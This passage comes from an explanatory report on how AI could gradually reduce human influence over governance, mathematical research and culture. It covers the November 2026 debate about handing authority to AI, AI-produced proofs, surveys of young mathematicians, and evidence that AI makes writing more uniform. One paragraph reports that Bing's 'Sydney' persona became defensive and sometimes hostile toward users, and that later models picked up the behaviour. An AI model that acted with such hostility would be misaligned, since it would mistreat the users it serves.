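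Sahoo argues that the neglect reinforces itself, because each crisis uses up money and takes experts away from long-term problems. Officials then hand more decisions to AI to save time and gradually lose the skill to question it. The AI may keep pursuing the values people held when its goals were set, even after the public's values have changed.

In Sahoo's simulation of this process, people's capacity to govern passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest AI decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems delay that point to 25 to 35 years. These figures come from Sahoo's equations, not from data on real governments, so they are weak evidence of whether or when societies would reach that point. Governments do sometimes act on slow problems, as in 1987, when they agreed to cut the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

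The proposed remedies make sense whatever the dates turn out to be. Sahoo would give institutions that work on long-term problems a budget that only a supermajority could change. People would also have to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, even where AI would be quicker, because they lose the ability to govern if they don't practise.

### The dispute of November 2026

People might also hand decisions to AI on purpose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. Ball rejects this future and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), thinks people in the industry accept it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*,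 an essay of personal views, Ball blames competition between companies, as Critch does in the production web story.

On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report relied on people familiar with the company's internal discussions and on Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In 2024, he had predicted that AI would lead research projects and give people orders, and had described a possible economy where AI systems decide how to distribute resources. Mills also reported his view that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Earlier in November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr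 Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both argued for keeping people in control.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions, he wrote, and the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Automating such tasks could save many lives, he thought, but society might need to slow automation where it threatens jobs and limit it where AI builds its own successors. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report, according to Castro.

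Most of the remarks in the Axios report fit Amodei's distinction, because they concern safety decisions or research rather than political power. His remark about distributing resources is closer to government, though he offered it as one possibility and suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* said that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. However, he did address his comment that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves, by pointing to Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for such weapons.

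The distinction is harder to draw inside a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. AI could do tasks such as choosing which tax returns to audit, drafting a clause or ranking applicants for public housing from start to finish. A ministry could automate each task for a good reason until its ministers were approving results they couldn't check, without anyone having chosen government by AI. Amodei's reply does not rule this out, although the limits he supports on some uses of AI could slow it.

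Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. OpenAI wants every leading company to follow shared standards, because a company that held back alone would fall behind. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies reject a handover but have no workable plan for avoiding one. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

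## How a field of research can lose its people, with mathematics in 2026 as the case

Researchers have less to fall back on than citizens, who may still have their votes after losing their bargaining power over a government. Research agencies pay researchers mainly for new results, so if AI can supply those results, researchers need to justify their salaries in another way. Pure mathematics, which studies numbers, shapes and abstract structures largely for their own sake, was the first academic field to face this problem in full.

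Much of the work starts from a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. They can settle it for good with a proof, which is a chain of logical steps showing that it is true, or with a single counterexample showing that it is false.

### The results of 2026

At the start of the year, an expert could still reassure a student. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, told a worried teenager that the field was quite safe, because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported the exchange in February, when Hairer and several colleagues were launching First Proof, a test built from questions in their own unpublished research. The best AI systems solved a few First Proof problems that month,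 six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*

In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than that. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when certain transformations can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reported that other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

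On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. The prize rules allow an outside force, but some mathematicians think using one sidesteps the question they cared about. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger, AI-assisted result that needs no outside force.

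The largest single release came on 6 October. OpenAI had given about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, which solved at least 372, or roughly 9%. The solutions filled 722 papers. Most needed only one prompt, and the average computing time was about three hours per solution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. Mowshowitz cites a ranking that puts 90 of the solved problems among the top 500 open problems in mathematics. By the middle of the month, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14. It did not publish the failures, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem are still too hard for AI.

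On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, released his own unfinished 900-page proof after nearly 12 years of work.

### Which parts of the work AI now does

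A mathematical result passes through several stages. Someone chooses a problem, someone proves the result, others check it, the community comes to understand it, and teachers pass it on. AI has advanced much further in some of these stages than in others.

People still choose most of the problems, and choosing well takes work. Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a website that tracks them (Quanta Magazine, 2026). People also posed OpenAI's 4,000 problems. But AI companies now decide which of these problems to work on, and their reasons can have little to do with mathematics. OpenAI says it put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked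 Out*.

AI has advanced most in proving theorems. It is often hard to tell how much of a proof came from AI. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, declined to count one as solved by AI because an author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's.

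Computers can also do much of the checking if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for software to verify each step. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. For the Riemann hypothesis, two tools compared Alpöge's statement with the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. For Navier–Stokes, researchers later found places where the written proof and the Lean version did not fully match, though nobody showed that the result was wrong. Only 127 of the 372 problems solved in October came with such code, and people have to check the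 rest.

Human understanding lags far behind the proofs. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested treating the October papers like a notebook found after a mathematician's death. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, a survey by three MIT students (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), one young researcher described a project that had stalled for weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper. The researcher could not understand even the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

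Humans still do most of the teaching. But AI can solve any standard homework problem, so in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), David Manderscheid, a professor at the University of Tennessee, suggests using oral exams and class presentations instead. Students also learn from AI directly. One survey respondent can now get a question about a paper answered without waiting to meet an adviser. Another has noticed professors sending students to AI when the students wanted a human mentor.

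### Why a flood of proofs weakens the reasons to train

Mathematicians could have left the proving to AI and kept choosing problems, understanding results and teaching if their careers and credit did not depend on new proofs. Hiring committees treat a journal's prestige as a sign of a good paper, and good papers as a sign of an able mathematician. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Baker agrees with the emerging view that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore AI's share in it, but asks who would then judge the candidates. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians always got credit for solving problems as a stand-in for producing new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this weakness by solving problems in bulk.

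The stand-in used to work because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding the subject. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, made a similar point in a July lecture. He said that solving a hard problem also taught mathematicians something and built a community around it, so nobody had to decide which of these goals mattered most. Tao thinks a problem can now be solved without achieving the other goals, and he expects someone to prove and verify a major result that no human can explain.

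Students feel the change first because they need problems that are small enough to finish but new enough to publish. One survey respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed for a generalisation of his own work. AI could now do that calculation easily, but doing it gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. Other respondents say partial results have become almost unpublishable, because someone may use AI to solve the full problem before the paper appears.

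Long projects have become riskier too. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Tao warned that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that even a rumour about someone's research could set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and that several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Some researchers already keep quiet about their work to protect themselves. One respondent says you can no longer list open questions at the end of a paper, where many students used to find their first problem.

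A subfield can lose its researchers even without AI. In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston described how he had quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but had explained the ideas behind them much less well. Other mathematicians left, and research on the topic collapsed. They could move to a neighbouring subfield, but AI is advancing across all of mathematics at once, which leaves far fewer subfields to move to.

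Funding could fall for the same reason. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a White House report that used AI's success in mathematics as a case study to support moving money away from "legacy" research institutions. One survey respondent imagines an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a junior researcher. Choosing AI would save money immediately, but the loss of a trained mathematician would show only years later.

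Tenured professors will keep their posts for decades even if fewer students enter the field, which could hide the damage. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that the first clear sign would be a drop in graduate enrolment, perhaps five to seven years away.

### What early-career mathematicians expect

Brandenberger and her co-authors looked for an earlier sign by surveying people who are still deciding whether to stay. They received 268 responses between 17 September and 8 October, about 85% from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics.

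The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives figures from the full survey's charts of the other answers. About 76% expected AI to make permanent academic posts harder to get, and 7% expected it to make them easier to get. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Eighty-six respondents said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six said they would be very happy.

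These results can't be generalized to the whole profession. The students sent the survey out through colleagues, departmental email lists and conference group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond. The people most upset about AI may have been the most likely to respond. Most respondents were in the United States. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have shaped the questions.

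The survey's timing also matters, because it opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when alarm was high, and nearly all the answers came in before the October release, which may have raised alarm further. The question behind the 69.9% does not mention AI, although it follows one that does, and other things can put young scientists off an academic career. In another survey, in March 2025, a third of the young biomedical researchers who had been planning an academic career said they no longer expected to pursue one. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) linked this to changes in US policy on research funding and foreign students. The same changes may explain some of the mathematicians' gloom.

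The written answers show AI's role much more clearly. One respondent gets more done than before but is more pessimistic about the future, because AI may soon overtake people at seeing the big picture too. Another felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because this made the respondent a checking machine instead of a collaborator. Several worry more that their job will stop being fun than that they will lose it.

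Others disagree. One respondent expects the flood of proofs to end a publish-or-perish culture that was already producing plenty of bad papers before AI. Another never did mathematics to make new discoveries personally: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." A third finds it illogical to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine does it better.

### Understanding as the product

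Many senior mathematicians have responded that proofs were never the main product. The fullest statement of this view is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of 16 people, including Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, published on 2 June. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

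Kra and the rest of the group hold that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgement as well as results, and that people need this expertise to use mathematics and to ask good new questions. They fear that researchers will start to favour problems because AI can solve them rather than because they matter. They recommend, among other things, asking for human explanations of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, disclosing the use of AI and building public research laboratories that are independent of the industry. They also want credit and responsibility to stay with people.

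The group had no way to make AI companies listen. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen Fields Medallists wrote in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI took advice from a new panel of nine leading mathematicians, published some of its model's reasoning and promised to fund conferences on the results. But the advisers had asked companies to stop testing unreleased models on advanced problems, and OpenAI released the October papers anyway. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reported that the Association for Human Mathematics then urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

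Manderscheid gives a practical reason to care about understanding mathematics. MRI scanners used to need many scans to build an image, and patients had to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, a small group of researchers, including Tao, found a way to use far fewer scans. They needed the right question and a deep knowledge of several areas of mathematics. A theorem that nobody understands would be hard to apply in this way.

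This argument gets weaker as AI gets better, because AI might learn to spot the applications too. People could still value understanding for itself, as they value music, but someone would have to pay for it. Tao and others use "digestion" to mean absorbing, simplifying and explaining a proof after a computer has verified it, and some mathematicians want PhD programmes to reward it. One survey respondent replies that tenured professors lead this conversation and that nobody is likely to fund digestion on a large scale. That objection is serious, because although governments pay for scholarship that has no practical use, they support far fewer historians of mathematics than mathematicians.

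Without such support, the worst outcome may be the one Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, has described, in which the literature grows enormously but no community of experts shares an understanding of it. Almost all of mathematics would then resemble the areas that survive only in decades-old papers nobody reads.

### The case for optimism

Machines have taken over parts of mathematics before, and mathematicians moved on to other parts. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that calculations that once counted as research had become mere computation, and that his colleagues had always kept just ahead of the machines. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal this July, expects this to continue, with people supplying new theories and frameworks, AI filling in the technical details, and mathematicians continuing to revise what counts as a detail.

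The way some mathematicians work now is evidence for this view. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using AI for routine work that would once have taken weeks, and compared his new role to a conductor's, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook whenever he needed a method from an unfamiliar area, without knowing whether it would help. AI now finds the relevant results, and he is more motivated to read them because he knows he needs them. He decides what a project is about and which methods to try before he asks AI to prove anything.

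AI results can also give people new things to do. A week after OpenAI's unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique and disproved another major conjecture. An AI proof does not have to end research on a subject if mathematicians understand it well enough to reuse it. Students in India have used the October papers to learn which problems are open in the areas that interest them.

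Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal alongside Deng and then joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that people can stay ahead of AI for much longer. He says sceptics first thought that language models would never do mathematics, and then that they would do contest problems but never research. He expects the belief that AI can't build new theories to prove wrong too. Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would bring a golden age, though probably a short one, by doing the boring parts of proofs. The results of 2026 support Tsimerman's view on problems that someone has already stated precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about inventing theories, which few tests measure.

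Another reason for optimism would hold even if Tsimerman were right. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He argues that mathematicians would rush in instead of going home, ask about the problems they had always wondered about, and work until they understood the answers. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), Pavel Etingof of MIT similarly advises young mathematicians to make the most of AI to know more mathematics.

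Litt's library is appealing and doesn't depend on AI having limits, but its visitors have already been trained to know what the Riemann hypothesis is, see why it matters, and follow a long explanation. Later generations will include such visitors only if universities keep spending years teaching people who will probably never be the first to prove anything. The writer and mathematician David Bessis does not expect the old way of doing mathematics to survive, but he thinks something will replace it because people will still want to understand the world.

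### A narrower range of questions in science

In other sciences, AI may be narrowing what people study without replacing them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading research projects more than a year earlier. But research that used AI, taken as a whole, covered a range of topics about 4.6% smaller, and the scientists involved engaged 22% less with one another's work.

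This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established questions. Each scientist gains by following the data, but scientists collectively study a narrower range of topics. The study can't prove that AI caused all of this, because ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may have adopted it first. The 4.6% contraction is also modest. Most of the papers date from before AI agents could carry out research on their own, and it is unclear whether agents would narrow the range further or make neglected topics practical to study.

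The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett suggest why scientists might not notice the narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that people who rely on AI can mistake the questions it handles well for all the questions worth asking, and can believe they understand a phenomenon when they only have a tool that predicts it. Their evidence is research on how people misjudge their own knowledge, not an experiment on working scientists. But one mathematician in the MIT survey describes a very similar experience. AI's endless suggestions keep this person from getting stuck, but they have also led the person to miss some obvious ideas, because it is hard to look for a sixth idea after already having five.

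### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 22.4%.

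The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the result suggests that even established skills can fade within months. It is not conclusive, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods and the doctors may have been busier in the second. The figures also leave out examinations done with the AI on, in which patients may have been better off than before. A fading skill does the most harm when the tool fails, or when a hospital relies on the doctor to catch the tool's mistakes.

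Students, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. A survey respondent who asks AI to explain difficult arguments finds it harder each time to work through one alone. FutureEd reports that AI tutors that withhold the answer until students have reasoned through a problem have raised achievement in controlled experiments. Such tutors should make students spend longer on each problem, but data from ALEKS, an online learning system, show students spending less time, which suggests that many use AI to skip the work.

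Employers and universities can make the loss permanent if they stop paying for training. A doctor whose skill has faded can practise it again, and a student who relied on AI can take a course without it, as long as someone is left to teach them. If a department stops hiring junior researchers for 20 years, it loses the people who would have taught the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills if they believe AI will take those skills over. In mathematics this could begin well before AI can do all of a mathematician's work, because a student choosing a PhD has to guess what the field will look like in ten years.

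### What is special about mathematics

AI reached mathematics early partly because software can check a formal proof without human help. The Leiden group explains that developers can therefore generate and mark vast numbers of problems, which gives them almost unlimited feedback for training. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, whereas a biologist has to grow cells and wait to test a new idea. Understanding AI suggests that AI could be superhuman at mathematics while still struggling with tasks such as planning a wedding. It could also be superhuman at mathematics for years while other sciences still need people to run experiments.

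Mathematics also uses up its problems in a way that most professions don't. Once someone has proved a theorem, nobody gets credit for proving it again. A hospital receives new patients every day, and a junior doctor can do useful work while learning from a case that resembles thousands of earlier ones. Hospitals won't run out of cases for training, but they have to decide to give some to trainees when AI could handle them faster.

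In another respect, mathematics may be better protected than most fields. Many mathematicians want to understand the mathematics themselves, and nobody can do that for them. Patients mainly want to get well, and few would insist that their doctor understand the treatment if an AI reliably chose a better one. The desire to understand gives people a reason to keep doing mathematics after AI has surpassed them, but others would need a different reason to pay them for it.

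## Culture, conversation and personal judgement

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could turn culture away from human interests, just as it could the economy and the state. They define culture broadly, as beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. People sing, tell stories and argue with their friends whether or not anyone pays them, so they might keep creating as much as ever. But they could still lose influence over which ideas and styles spread.

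### How ideas spread through people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. A recipe, a slogan or a religious rule lasts as long as people keep copying it, and what people copy most becomes most common. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good way of settling quarrels does. Others spread by exploiting people's fears, like a chain letter that threatens bad luck.

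All these ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which limited the harm that a successful idea could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have almost none today. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to lose out to others, and the ideas disappeared with them. The limit was loose, and ideologies have still led people to commit genocide.

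An idea that AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated to one another might not need people to survive, so it could keep spreading even after it had ruined its believers. This extreme case would require AI that runs largely without people. Today, people have to pay for the computers and can switch them off. In the milder case, which has already begun, AI takes over only part of the work of making, choosing and passing on material.

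### What changes when AI does the copying

AI may favour different material from what people would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues expect material to have an advantage if AI systems can easily understand it and pass it on, or if it benefits those systems. Musicians and video makers already adapt their work to recommendation algorithms, and writers could eventually adapt theirs to AI readers.

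Scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is an early example. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for a leading AI conference. According to an earlier analysis, AI had written or heavily edited 21% of them. These AI reviews scored papers one point higher on average. They put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale. If researchers learned to write for such reviewers, AI would influence even the papers they wrote without it.

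Culture could also change faster. An advertiser can already test two versions of a headline and keep the one that gets more clicks. With AI, an advertiser or someone spreading a rumour could test thousands of versions and keep whatever worked. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took decades to learn to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They worry that people would have less time to learn to resist the next harmful idea, even if AI were designed only to hold their attention.

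Developers train language models largely on text from the web, some of which was written by AI, so later models can learn the habits of earlier ones. This can also spread the biases of the original data, which contains far more text from some cultures than from others. Earlier research cited in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that AI assistance can shift culturally distinct ways of writing towards the styles a model has learned best.

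"Sydney" is a small example of the training loop. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile. Users shared the strangest conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

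Users coaxed out the Sydney persona, journalists made it famous and developers chose the training data. Sahoo (2026) therefore overstates the case in *Memetic Capture* by arguing that the training loop spread Sydney without human help. A chatbot's habit can reach other chatbots through the web without anyone intending it, but in this case people noticed, and AI companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to keep the persona from appearing.

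### Would people notice?

Sahoo calls a more advanced stage "memetic capture", where a meme is any idea or habit that spreads by copying. At that stage, AI would have taken over so much of the making, choosing and discussing of culture that culture no longer mainly served people, and people could no longer tell.

Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous area for people to lose influence in because the loss would be hard to notice. Someone who loses a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so a person whose tastes and values AI had gradually changed might be content. Boycotts and elections would not help if nobody felt anything was wrong.

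The argument is right that relying on complaints has a weakness, but it is hard to test, because people could be content either because they are fine or because AI has captured them. Culture has always changed what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies, and few people who hold that ideal regard the change as a loss.

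Sahoo proposes an index that would combine four measures: the share of popular works made by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people talk to one another rather than to AI, and how varied AI's output is compared with human work. The index wouldn't depend on whether people complain. Researchers have begun to measure some of its components separately.

### How much of the web and music AI makes

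By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web, starting in January 2019. AI detectors make mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and used pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often each wrongly flagged human writing. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If it kept growing at the later rate, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029.

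AI text is much more common on some kinds of page than on others:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites with the fewest important links to them | 27.5% |
| Sites with the most important links to them | 11.6% |

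Nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021 came from poorly connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the roughly 900 best-connected sites, where AI text is least common. People therefore probably read less AI text than its share of pages suggests. The figures also combine pages that AI wrote from scratch with pages that AI only polished.

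Other estimates are lower. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages with a single detector. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, Pew found signs of AI writing on 10% of the pages from July 2026 and on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. The trend among new pages is also uncertain. Visokay and colleagues cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026.

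AI-generated music makes up a far larger share of uploads than of listening. The French streaming service Deezer received around 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. By June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but AI tracks made up only 1–3% of listening, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In 2025, up to 85% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all plays.

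Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so its figures don't show how popular those tracks would be if it promoted them. Some listeners come across AI music elsewhere without realising it. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of streaming users, 74% thought their playlists contained none.

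### Loss of variety

Controlled experiments suggest that AI can improve each person's writing while making a group's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews one by Doshi and Hauser, in which people who could use ideas from a language model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Another experiment found the same with brainstorming, even though each participant felt more productive.

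AI can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and didn't sound like them. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with weaker opinions may simply have relied on it more.

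A second test by the same researchers avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their own drafts, and the researchers had three AI models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. One student had written that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars, and a model asked to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps".

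It is much harder to show that writing outside the laboratory has become less varied. Researchers usually measure variety by having a program turn each text into a list of numbers and then calculating how close the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this method can be badly misleading, because some programs rate longer texts as more alike regardless of content.

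Liu had earlier found that conservatives' comments on the discussion site Reddit seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less. To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for length properly. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which the original method wrongly counted as a change in what they were saying. Length also explained all of an apparent loss of variety on the technical sites of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network.

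These corrections weaken claims about whole websites but do not undermine the experiments. Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's effect as real, and warn that one common correction for the measurement problem can wrongly make the effect appear reversed.

Style may converge before ideas do. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that people submitted to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in its wording but not in its approach to the problem. More contestants also chose 42 as the starting number for random calculations, a programmers' joke taken from a comic novel, and AI models seem to have reinforced the habit. But code has to work and the contests reward good solutions, so contestants have more reason to look for a different approach than someone writing a routine email does.

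Words that AI uses often also seem to have become more common in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated how often speakers would have used the words without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to it. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI helped write.

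*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids that problem by looking only at unscripted podcasts. It also finds a rise, but a weaker one than in writing. Some of the words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, so AI may have sped up an existing trend. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI text each of them came across.

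A few more people saying "delve" does no harm, but the finding suggests that people pick up habits from AI without meaning to. They might pick up opinions in the same way. The models' preference for these words probably comes from a stage of training in which people rate their answers, so the raters' tastes may have influenced speakers who had never heard of them.

### What audiences want

Most people say they care whether a person made the music they hear. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music, 67% thought AI could reduce creativity in music production, and 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, as Wendel reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). But only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.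 Deezer commissioned the survey and sells a tool that detects AI music, so it has a commercial interest in demand for labels.

Attitudes vary by country and can change quickly. In Brazil, 61% saw AI as a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, the figure fell 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%.

Despite this preference, 97% of people in the 2025 edition of the survey failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Tossing a coin for each song would sort all three correctly one time in eight, more often than the 3% of people who succeeded, so the AI songs may have been chosen because they were especially convincing. Listeners seem to care where a song came from rather than how it sounds, and they can act on that only if someone tells them its origin.

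### Chatbots and personal judgement

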